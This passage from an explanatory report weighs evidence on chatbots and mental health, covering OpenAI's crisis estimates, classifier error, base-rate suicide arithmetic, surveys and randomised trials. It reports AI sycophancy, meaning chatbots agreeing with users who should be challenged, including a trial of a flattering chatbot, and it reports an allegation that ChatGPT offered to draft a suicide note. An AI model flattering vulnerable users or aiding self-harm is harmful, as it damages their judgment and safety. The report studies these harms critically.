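| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added. The suicide percentage for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the percentage for messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

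These percentages describe a single week, and the share over a year depends on how long people stay in crisis. The yearly figure would be 0.07 percent if the same users showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 3.6 percent if a completely different group did so each week.

The estimates include people in distress from any cause, many of whom would have been in distress without ChatGPT. Platformer cites a figure from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity, that 12.6 percent of Americans aged 18 to 25 seriously considered suicide during 2024. OpenAI's much lower figure of 0.15 percent doesn't show that ChatGPT users are unusually healthy, because it counts only people who expressed a suicidal plan or intent to the chatbot in a single week.

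A series of estimates over time would be more useful than a single one, especially if it showed what happened when OpenAI changed its models, but there is no earlier estimate. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators initially looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for self-harm or psychological distress.

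OpenAI's later publications haven't filled the gap. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentioned 900 million weekly users and new safety features but gave no new estimate of how many users were in crisis. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50 percent. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), figures the company released in October showed that teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2 percent used it for more than three hours at a stretch.

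Outside testing has also focused on chatbots' replies. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models, and found that newer models responded much better to obvious crises. Such simulations can test how a chatbot treats a suicidal user, but can't measure how many real users are suicidal.

### How a good classifier can miscount

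OpenAI's estimates depend on a classifier, a program that flags conversations showing signs of a crisis. Any classifier will miss some people in crisis and flag some people who are fine, such as a novelist writing a suicidal character or a student asking about the symptoms of mania. These mistaken flags are called false positives.

When a condition is rare, almost everyone the classifier examines is healthy, so even a tiny error rate among healthy people produces many false positives. OpenAI notes in a footnote that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

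The invented examples below show how much this matters. In each, the classifier flags 700 of a million users, or 0.07 percent.

| Users really in crisis | Crises the classifier catches | Healthy users it flags by mistake | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| 500 | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 100 | 700 |

In the first row, nobody is in crisis, and the classifier is right about 99.93 percent of users. In the last row, the true rate is 0.2 percent, almost three times the measured rate. Anyone who sees only the 700 flags can't tell which row is closest to the truth.

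The first row is unrealistic, since some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users must be psychotic or manic in any given week. But the true figure could be well above or well below 560,000. OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods improved. In a separate post about its safeguards, OpenAI said that the classifiers it uses to block content sometimes underestimate how serious a conversation is, so false negatives are a concern as well as false positives.

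Researchers can correct for both kinds of mistake if they know how often each occurs. To measure those rates, clinicians would have to read a random sample of the flagged conversations and a much larger sample of the unflagged ones, where missed crises are rare. In its post, OpenAI gives neither error rate and does not say whether it adjusted its estimates. Clinicians' judgments would also be an imperfect standard. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

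Rarity also makes it hard to measure how often ChatGPT responds badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compared new models with old ones on live conversations and warned that the results had wide error bars because bad replies in sensitive situations were so uncommon.

### Why 0.013 percent does not confirm 0.07 percent

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013 percent "converges with" OpenAI's 0.07 percent. But OpenAI's figure is more than five times as large, and the two measure different things, so the comparison is not a good reason to trust either.

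| | Vanderbilt, 0.013% | OpenAI, 0.07% |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Mental health patients at one American medical centre, whether or not they used chatbots | ChatGPT users, whether or not they were patients |
| Time window | About 40 months | One week |
| Definition of a case | A diagnosed psychotic disorder and a note describing chatbot use that made it worse | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause |

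Each difference could greatly change the result. OpenAI might count a psychotic man who tells ChatGPT that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. Vanderbilt would count him as a case of AI psychosis only if his doctors learned about his conversations with it and wrote that these had made him worse. If chatbots never worsened anyone's psychosis, an accurate Vanderbilt count would be zero, but OpenAI's figure could be the same as it is now.

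Bergson and colleagues describe their figure as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, but this description is easy to misread. All 28 patients had that diagnosis, but the denominator of 215,712 includes people treated for any mental health problem. Dividing by psychotic patients alone would give a higher rate. If, hypothetically, 5 percent of the patients had a psychotic disorder, the rate among them would be 0.26 percent, twenty times the published one.

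The Danish study's figure matches OpenAI's more closely, but only by coincidence. Its 38 patients are 0.07 percent of 53,974, the same as OpenAI's figure to two decimal places. But the 38 include people with eating disorders and anxiety, and the notes cover almost three years. Counting only the 11 patients with delusions would give 0.02 percent. With so many possible definitions and time windows, some pair of small percentages was likely to agree.

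### Deaths to expect by coincidence

Suppose that ChatGPT has no effect on suicide at all, and that its users die by suicide at about 9 per 100,000 a year, roughly the worldwide rate. With 800 million weekly users, the expected number of deaths is:

800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 a year

That is almost 1,400 a week, all among people who had recently used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* now puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion, which would raise the figure to more than 90,000 a year.

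These numbers are rough, because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population and suicide rates vary widely with age, sex and country. But the estimate would have to be about a thousand times too high for coincidental deaths to be rare. A report that someone used ChatGPT and then died by suicide is therefore, on its own, almost no evidence that ChatGPT contributed.

Many of the people who died would have talked to ChatGPT about suicide simply because they were suicidal and it was available. If only one in twenty did, there would be 3,600 chat logs a year from people who discussed suicide with it and later died. For comparison, the coordinated proceeding against OpenAI in San Francisco had 33 cases by December 2026, though not every user who dies has a family that finds the log or wants to sue.

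However, the calculation doesn't show that ChatGPT is blameless. Coincidence explains why a person who died had used a chatbot, and even why they had told it about their plans, but not why the chatbot would offer to draft a suicide note, which Adam Raine's parents allege ChatGPT did.

A large background number can also hide a real effect. If ChatGPT increased its users' risk of suicide by 1 percent, about 720 more people would die each year, many times the number of deaths that have reached the news or the courts. Nobody could detect those 720 by comparing total deaths with the expected 72,000, because nobody knows the background rate among users precisely enough. A rate of 9.1 per 100,000 instead of 9 would mean 800 more deaths even if ChatGPT had no effect.

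To detect an excess among chatbot users, researchers would have to count suicides over the same period in users and non-users matched on at least age, sex, country and earlier mental illness. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 50 percent increase in risk, by the usual statistical standard, they would need to follow about 900,000 people in each group for a year. For a 10 percent increase, they would need about 18 million in each.

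Death registers cover populations of that size but don't record who used a chatbot, and OpenAI has no systematic record of which ChatGPT users died. A study would have to link the registers to OpenAI's user records, with strong privacy protections, and would also need medical histories to deal with confounding. Finding similar non-users will get harder as chatbots spread, because the people who still avoid them may be unusual in other ways.

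Psychosis would be easier to study than suicide because it is more common and patients survive to answer questions. Bergson and colleagues recommend that psychiatrists routinely ask about AI use, and that researchers follow patients over time and collect their chat logs. Recorded cases would probably jump as soon as clinics began asking, even if the illness had not become more common. To learn whether chatbot users are at greater risk, researchers would also have to ask the same questions of people who never became psychotic.

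## Surveys and studies that follow users over time

Unlike searches of hospital records, surveys also reach chatbot users who stayed well, so researchers can compare heavy users with everyone else. The psychiatrist Roy Perlis and his colleagues published two such comparisons in 2026, and the results seem to conflict. In January they reported more depression among people who used AI every day, but in May they reported that frequent users had not become more depressed over time than other people.

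### More depression among daily users

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 20,847 American adults conducted in April and May 2025. About one in ten used AI at least daily, and 32.0 percent of these daily users reached the PHQ-9 threshold for probable depression, compared with 25.9 percent of other respondents.

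The researchers then adjusted for age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and whether people lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside. Daily users still had 1.29 times the odds of reaching the threshold (95% interval 1.15 to 1.46). If 25.9 percent of people reach the threshold, multiplying their odds by 1.29 raises the share to about 31.1 percent, which makes them about 20 percent more likely to reach it (a relative risk of 1.20), not 29 percent.

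People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher on average than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. Doctors usually consider a patient meaningfully better or worse only after a change of about five points on this 27-point scale. But an average gap of one point could mean that many people feel slightly worse or that a few feel much worse.

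Heavy internet use in general doesn't seem to explain the gap. AI use was unrelated to social media use in this sample, and adjusting for social media made no real difference. Only personal use of AI, not use for work or school, was associated with higher depression scores. This could be because intimate conversations with chatbots are harmful, or because unhappy people have more personal things to ask about.

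The link was strongest at ages 45 to 64, where daily users had 1.54 times the odds, and was not statistically significant at 18 to 24. Only 214 daily users were under 25, so the survey could easily have missed an effect in that group. The paper's summary misleadingly describes the link as stronger among younger users.

Perlis and colleagues surveyed each person once and did not know who had a psychiatric diagnosis before starting to use AI. They acknowledge that their results fit depression leading to AI use just as well as the reverse.

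The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who asked AI about their health had 46 percent greater odds of screening positive for depression and 52 percent greater odds for anxiety. Reverse causation is especially likely here because people with symptoms have more reason to ask about their health, and the large sample doesn't rule it out.

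Research on psychosis has the same ambiguity. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* reports a survey of 952 people about unusual experiences that can precede psychosis. People who had used AI reported about as much distress from these experiences as people who never had. But people who used it several times a day averaged 21.75 on the distress scale, against 12.71 for less frequent users. Such frequent use may be harmful, or people in the early stages of psychosis may be more likely to use chatbots this often.

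### Building a trial out of survey answers

For their second paper, Perlis and colleagues used target trial emulation, a method for analysing observational data. According to *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research*, the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins divided the method into two steps. Researchers first write the protocol for the randomised trial they would ideally run, then imitate each part of it as closely as their data allow.

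In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) applied the method to three waves of a national survey, conducted between June 2024 and January 2025.

| Part of the protocol | A randomised trial | The emulated trial |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults who agree to take part | 19,099 American adults who answered the survey |
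| Exposure | Researchers tell some people to use AI often and others to use it less | 2,862 people reported using AI several times a week or more |
| Starting point | The day of assignment | The first survey |
| Making the groups alike | Chance | Weighting |
| Outcome | Depression score some months later | PHQ-9 score of the 3,109 people who returned |

Eligibility should depend only on what researchers know at the start of a study. They can reduce reverse causation by excluding people who are already ill at that point. In *The risk associated with ultra-processed food intake on depressive symptoms*, an emulated trial of older people's diets, the researchers repeated their analysis without participants who were depressed at the outset, so any depression among the rest was more likely to be new.

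The exposure should be something researchers could have told people to do. "Use AI several times a week" meets that test, although it doesn't specify what for. Habits can also change during a study. The diet researchers assumed that older people would keep eating much as before. That assumption is harder to make about AI use in late 2024, when many people were just starting to use it.

When researchers group people by their AI use at the start of a study, later events can't change who belongs in each group. Suppose they instead counted people as frequent users only if they used AI often in both June and December. Anyone who quit in September because AI was making them miserable would be left out of the group, and AI would look safer than it was. Perlis and colleagues avoided this mistake by using people's answers to the first survey.

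But those answers don't show when each person started using AI. Many of the 2,862 frequent users had presumably been using it for months. If it had already made some of them depressed, their scores would have been high from the start, and an analysis of later changes would miss that harm.

Weighting takes the place of random assignment. In the invented study in the first section, chatbots looked harmful only because twice as many users as non-users had been depressed before. To correct the imbalance, researchers could count each non-user with earlier depression twice and each of the other non-users as three-quarters of a person. The 2,000 non-users with earlier depression would then count as 4,000 and the other 8,000 as 6,000, the same mix as among the users. The number of non-users who became depressed during the year would be:

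240 × 2 + 160 × 0.75 = 600

That is 6 percent of 10,000, exactly the rate among users, so the apparent harm disappears.

Weighting works perfectly in this example because earlier depression is the only difference that matters, and the researchers measured it. With real data, researchers can't be sure they have measured every difference that matters. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* therefore stresses that emulated trials are still observational studies. Their results are causal only if, after weighting, the groups don't differ in any other way that affects the outcome, and if every kind of person in the study had some chance of being in either group.

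After weighting, the change in depression scores was 0.18 points lower among frequent users than among other participants, a slight difference in the frequent users' favour. The 95% interval ran from −0.94 to 0.59, so chance could easily explain the difference. Perlis and colleagues concluded that AI use is unlikely to make most American adults more depressed.

### How much the null result rules out

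The top of that interval, 0.59, is well below the gap of about one point in the January paper. If the emulated trial is sound, frequent use probably doesn't explain most of that gap. Perlis and colleagues suggest in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* that confounding may have produced the earlier link. However, the one-point gap was between daily users and people who never used AI, while the emulated trial compared people who used it several times a week with everyone who used it less. The interval is also consistent with a benefit of almost a point.

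The biggest weakness of the emulated trial is that only 3,109 of the 19,099 participants, or 16.3 percent, answered the second survey. If AI made a tenth of frequent users worse by five points, the average for all frequent users would rise by 0.5. But if those who got worse were half as likely as the others to answer the second survey, the average among frequent users who answered would rise by only about 0.26. Weighting people by their answers to the first survey could not fully correct this, because the harm happened after that survey.

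The emulated trial's data are also old. The trial came out four months after the January paper, but its last answers date from 8 January 2025, before the January paper's survey began. Both results could therefore be right about their own period. The trial followed people for less than seven months, so it would have missed any harm that builds up over years. It also ended before most of ChatGPT's growth and before the release of the models most people use now. Newer models may be safer, as Transluce's simulated crises suggest, so the old data could overstate today's risk as well as understate it.

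The exposure was so broad that someone who asked AI to tidy up spreadsheets every morning counted as a frequent user, just like someone who talked to it about suicide every night. In *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, overall frequency of AI use was not linked to depressive symptoms, but particular uses were. Students who used AI to search for information or translate had slightly fewer symptoms, while those who used it for companionship had slightly more. Programming was also linked to more symptoms, and more strongly than companionship was. Using AI to debug code seems unlikely to make students depressed, so these links may reflect differences among the students more than effects of AI.

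Even with perfect data, an average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose that AI raised the PHQ-9 scores of 1 percent of frequent users by 10 points, enough to take someone from no symptoms to probable depression, and had no effect on anyone else. The average would rise by:

0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.1 points

If 1 percent of frequent users got worse by 10 points, the average would rise by 0.1, which is well inside the interval from −0.94 to 0.59. Even if 5 percent did, the average would rise by only 0.5, still inside the interval. Yet 1 percent of 100 million frequent users is a million people. A study of the same design would need about 370,000 people to return to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 points.

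Perlis and colleagues looked for such a minority using causal forests, a machine-learning method that searches for types of people on whom an exposure has an unusually large or small effect, and found no significant variation. But if frequent users were 15 percent of those who returned, as they were of the original sample, there were about 470 of them, and 1 percent of that is about five people. No method could reliably pick out five people, especially if the survey didn't ask about whatever made them vulnerable, such as a family history of bipolar disorder.

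None of this is evidence that the hidden minority exists, since the same interval is also consistent with AI having lifted 1 percent of users out of depression. The result is good evidence against a large average effect on the adults who returned for follow-up, but it provides almost no information about rare, severe harm.

### Loneliness before and after chatbot use

Folk and Dunn (2026) studied a narrower kind of chatbot use over a longer period. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, they surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months, and 979 completed all four surveys. The researchers asked how often people had used chatbots socially, such as for company, regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings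 of loneliness, study finds* that 26 to 30 percent had done so in each survey.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, and the results agreed in one direction but not in the other.

| Measure | Did lonelier people later use chatbots more? | Did people who used chatbots more later become lonelier? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (a broader measure) | Yes | No significant effect |

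In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use probably wouldn't change much. Feelings of emotional isolation shift more easily, so an effect would appear in those feelings first.

That is plausible, but there is a less worrying explanation. To estimate the effect of chatbots, researchers have to allow for how lonely people already were, and a single question measures this poorly. Suppose two people give the same answer although one is much lonelier. If the lonelier one turns to a chatbot and later gives a worse answer, the chatbot will seem to have caused loneliness that was already there. A broader measure would catch more of the original difference, so the apparent effect would shrink, as it did here. The study can't show which explanation is right.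 Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and warn against drawing strong conclusions from them.

The finding that loneliness came first is firmer, since it held on both measures. But this evidence of reverse causation doesn't rule out harm. Lonely people could turn to chatbots and become lonelier as a result, as the emotional isolation results suggest.

When researchers question the same people repeatedly, they know that how someone feels in May could not have caused the chatbot use they reported in January. They can also compare each person with their earlier self, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as upbringing, but not of things that change. Someone who loses a job might start talking to a chatbot at once and feel isolated only months later, so the chatbot use would come first without causing the isolation.

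Folk and Dunn checked for some of these changes by asking about breakups, new relationships, moving house and becoming a parent. People who had been through a breakup tended to feel less socially connected four months later, but they didn't use chatbots more. Breakups are therefore unlikely to explain the link between chatbots and loneliness, though the researchers couldn't ask about everything that might explain it.

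Long gaps between surveys can also hide the order of events. If someone falls out with friends in February and starts using a chatbot in March, a survey in May will record both changes at once. More frequent surveys would help, although people may tire of answering them.

### Character.AI users a year later

People turn to Character.AI for company far more than they turn to a general assistant for it, so any effect of companionship should be easier to find there. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult Character.AI users in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*. Users who interacted with chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being overall, but those who used them for companionship reported lower well-being.

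The number of people who count as companionship users depends on the question asked. Only 11.8 percent named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51.0 percent described their relationship with them in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The measure of intensity is also odd, because it includes pride in using chatbots as well as time spent on them. People who are proud of using chatbots may well be happier than people who are embarrassed by it, whatever effect the chatbots have on them.

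In the study described in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), users with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to name companionship as their main use of chatbots. This suggests that isolation leads people to chatbots, though chatbot use could also increase isolation. The title goes further than the evidence, since the study questioned its participants only once.

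Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have since followed up a slightly larger group in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 users, 439 of whom answered a second survey about a year later. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using the chatbots.

The most useful result is that people who used chatbots more intensively at the first survey were little or no worse off a year later, after the researchers controlled for well-being at the first survey and chatbot use at the second. Each additional standard deviation of early use was associated with well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower (interval −0.13 to 0.06), a difference that could be due to chance. This estimate excludes any effect of early use through continued use, which the researchers put at another 0.03 standard deviations.

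The evidence for this second effect is weaker than the paper's subtitle, *Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction*, implies. Heavy users at the first survey tended to be heavy users at the second, and heavy users at the second survey had slightly lower well-being. But although the study spans a year, the researchers measured this later use and well-being at the same time. As with a single survey, the results therefore can't distinguish someone who became unhappy in the spring and then began talking to chatbots every night from someone whom the chatbots made unhappy.

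Zhang and colleagues tried to deal with this by simulating how much people might have used chatbots between the surveys. They blended each person's two answers in different proportions and tested whether the blended figure was still associated with lower well-being. It was, but the association weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. That would happen if unhappiness led people to use chatbots more, but also if chatbots did harm that soon faded. The simulation can't distinguish between the two, because it adds no information about what people did between the surveys.

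The proposed explanation is that chatbots displace human company. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about time with other people only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether it fell after people took up chatbots or was already low.

The study also lost 63 percent of its original participants, mostly because they had left Prolific, the recruitment website. Participants with lower well-being at the first survey were more likely to return, and so were less intensive users. People who drop out of such studies are therefore not always the unhappy ones. This pattern also makes the raw averages misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 people at the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second, but those who returned were less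 happy to begin with. The researchers adjusted for the kinds of people who tended to return, but they could not adjust for what happened to the others during the year.

More surveys with fewer dropouts would show the order of events more clearly, but people would still choose their own chatbot use, often because of how they feel. To remove that influence, researchers have to assign chatbot use at random, as Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did with 981 people over four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*.

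## Randomised trials of using and giving up chatbots

Random assignment removes reverse causation, because people's moods can't affect which group they are assigned to. It also removes confounding, even by factors that nobody measured, except for chance differences between the groups, which shrink as the groups get larger.

Participants can still drop out, ignore their instructions or give the answers they think the researchers want. The result also depends on what the comparison group did.

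### The choice of comparison

Fang and colleagues gave every participant a chatbot and varied how they used it. Nobody in the trial abstained, so it can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, as Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) point out in *Optimising for Flourishing*.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a Canadian trial in which researchers assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted with Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Others texted with a fellow student they didn't know, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Comparing the chatbot group with each of the other two gives quite different impressions of the chatbot.

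Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but Sam did no more than the journal to reduce loneliness. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, by around 9 percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam looks mildly helpful when compared only with the journal, but like a poor substitute for human company when compared only with texting a fellow student. Neither comparison suggests that Sam made anyone lonelier.

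Comparing people who use a chatbot with people who don't measures the total effect of use, including the effect of the time it takes up. If the comparison group plays word games instead, the trial removes the effect of spending ten minutes a day on a phone. Comparing two chatbots can isolate the effect of one feature, such as flattery, but can't show whether people would be better off with neither.

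### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues took chatbots away from people who already used them, whereas most trials give a chatbot to people who might not have chosen one. Dora Zhao, who led the study, told Dolan that the team wanted to study sustained use because AI assistants were already common when they planned the trial (*A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, 2026).

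Between May and July 2026, the researchers assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. All participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

The table gives the differences between the two groups in standard deviations. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the longer break had no effect.

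| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks after the break |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 (p = 0.03) | −0.16 (p = 0.02) |
| Emotional state | No significant effect | 0.08 (p = 0.29) |
| Broader well-being | No significant effect | 0.07 (p = 0.32) |

The two-week group also reported seeing people in person more often (0.18 standard deviations) and having more social support (0.10). Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would normally have asked an AI. When the researchers asked this group how their social lives had changed, 41.5 percent of the answers described an improvement, 42.3 percent little or no change, and 8.8 percent a worse or mixed experience.

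The loneliness result is not very secure. Its p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. Dolan notes that the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 0.30, three times the difference they found. They also departed from the analysis they had registered in advance, although Zhao and colleagues report that a check closer to the original plan gave estimates of similar size and direction.

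Drug trials can use a placebo to hide which treatment participants are getting (blinding), but participants in this study knew whether they had lost ChatGPT for a day or a fortnight. People in the two-week group might have expected to socialise more and answered accordingly. The researchers gave the other group a one-day break partly to make the study's purpose harder to guess. If participants had just wanted to please the researchers, they would probably have reported better moods too, and they didn't. The gap between the groups in daily social contact also widened gradually over the two weeks, as one would expect if people were changing their habits.

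People who completed the two-week break earned a bonus of $80, compared with $5.71 for the one-day break. The extra money is unlikely to have reduced loneliness, but the payment affected who took part. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which people who relied on ChatGPT for company might well have refused to do.

The payment may also have affected who stayed in the study. Two weeks after the break, 76 percent of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey, but only 66 percent of the one-day group did. At the same response rate, 34 more people in the one-day group would have answered. If those 34 had been half a standard deviation less lonely than the others, after allowing for their earlier scores, including them would have reduced the gap from 0.16 to about 0.09. They could equally have been lonelier, which would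 make the true gap larger. The researchers used a statistical method to deal with missing answers, but it works only if the information they had collected explains who dropped out.

Oddly, the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.16 once everyone could use AI again. People may have kept up their new social habits, and the two-week group said they were still using AI less, but the usage data that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. The increase is also small enough to be chance.

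The null results on mood and well-being are not strong evidence that AI has no effect on them. At follow-up, the interval for emotional state ran from about −0.07 to 0.22, so giving up AI might have improved people's moods by a fifth of a standard deviation.

These participants used AI mainly for practical purposes. Most of them (84.4 percent) used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2 percent of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. The trial is therefore some of the best evidence so far that ordinary use of AI assistants could cause diffuse harm, by giving people less need to ask each other for help. It provides almost no evidence about people who treat a chatbot as a partner or turn to it in a crisis.

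### Giving people a companion or a coach

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested the effect of starting to use a chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health (a measure of belonging and satisfaction with relationships).

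This trial could easily have missed a small effect. With about 78 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. It would usually miss a difference of 0.10, the size Zhao and colleagues found.

Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a pattern within the Replika group. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their relationships, which the researchers say may be cause for concern. But these people also said its effect was more positive. The study did not randomly assign people to see Replika as humanlike, so this part has the same weaknesses as a survey.

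The trial also gives some evidence that companion chatbots are not unusually addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika in a follow-up four weeks later. However, people who seek out a companion chatbot may form habits more readily than people paid to talk to one.

Trials of apps designed to improve mental health have produced more positive results. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American undergraduates to get an app called Flourish or go without it for six weeks. Its AI chatbot suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment, going for a walk or writing in a journal. By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings (a difference of 0.33 standard deviations) and a greater sense of belonging. Loneliness fell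 in both groups but slightly faster among those with the app. The researchers found no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

These benefits are plausible but uncertain. Most p-values were between 0.02 and 0.05, and the researchers tested many outcomes, so one or two of the apparent benefits could easily be due to chance. The control group had no alternative activity, so some of the improvement may have come from having something new to do or expecting it to help. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third owns shares in it, although researchers without a financial interest led recruitment and data collection.

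A longer trial used a more demanding comparison, face-to-face group therapy. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that distressed university students who used a conversational AI platform were less anxious after 12 weeks than those assigned to group therapy.

### Flattering and neutral chatbots

Many of the case reports and lawsuits concern chatbots that agreed with users when they should have challenged them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this behaviour in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They recruited 1,400 American adults and analysed data from 1,364. They assigned people to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers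 chose topics on which flattery could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o, and participants didn't know which type they had. Such blinding is a big advantage of comparing chatbots with one another, since people know whether they have a chatbot.

After three weeks, people with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The flattering chatbot's users still spent just as much time with other people. They were almost as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family.

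The researchers had registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not as one of their four main outcomes. Apart from preference for advice from AI, the flattering chatbot had no significant effect on the main outcomes: how well people felt understood by others, how open they were to being wrong, and how favourably they compared themselves with others. The drop in social satisfaction is therefore not yet a settled finding and should be tested in another trial. The type of chatbot made no difference to people's emotional well-being.

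One group used no AI, but Ruan and colleagues note that the published results mainly compare the flattering chatbot with the neutral one. The results support the claim that a less flattering chatbot would be better for people's social lives, but not that people would be better off without a chatbot. Developers may be reluctant to make chatbots less flattering, since 54.6 percent of the 500 people in a separate experiment chose the flattering chatbot over the neutral and challenging ones.

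### How all these results can be true

Zhao and colleagues interrupted a habit participants already had, while Guingrich and Graziano added ten minutes a day with a new product. Even if chatbots make people slightly lonelier by replacing small requests for help, three weeks of chatting with Replika wouldn't necessarily have that effect, because people could talk to Replika every evening and still ask colleagues for advice.

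Chatbots can also affect human contact in opposite ways, since Flourish encourages users to contact other people, whereas ChatGPT can reduce their need to. Changes in human contact could therefore explain both the benefit of Flourish and the harm that Zhao and colleagues found. They can't be the whole explanation, because people with the flattering chatbot became less satisfied without seeing others any less.

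Whether chatbots appear to help or harm also depends on which outcome is measured. Sam improved students' moods but didn't make them less lonely. Giving up AI did reduce loneliness, though it didn't improve people's moods. A company could truthfully advertise the improvement in mood from using Sam, while a critic could cite the reduction in loneliness from giving up AI.

None of these trials found a large average harm, which is mildly reassuring. But none lasted longer than 12 weeks, and none recruited schoolchildren, even though the best-known lawsuits concern teenagers. If harm builds up over years or falls mainly on a few vulnerable people, these trials could have missed it.

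### Why an ordinary trial can't measure suicide

Suppose researchers wanted to know whether using a chatbot doubles the risk of suicide. The rate in the United States is roughly 14 per 100,000 people a year, so they would be looking for an increase from 0.00014 to 0.00028. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, known as 80 percent power, each group would need about:

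7.85 × (0.00014 + 0.00028) ÷ (0.00028 − 0.00014)² ≈ 168,000 people

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Researchers would have to follow all 336,000 people for a year, and would expect about 24 deaths in one group and 47 in the other. Paying one group to abstain, at Zhao and colleagues' rate of $40 a week, would cost about $350 million.

We would expect only one suicide in about 300 trials of the same size and length as Zhao and colleagues', so we can't infer from the absence of suicides in one such trial whether chatbots raise or lower the risk.

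Researchers would need far fewer people if they studied a more common outcome in a higher-risk group. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* describes the plan for a trial among patients with roughly a 4 percent risk of attempting suicide within 18 months. The researchers needed 6,500 people per group for a 90 percent chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction in that risk. A similar trial of chatbots is conceivable, but it would have to recruit high-risk people, whom researchers usually exclude.

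### Vulnerable people and the ethics of exposure

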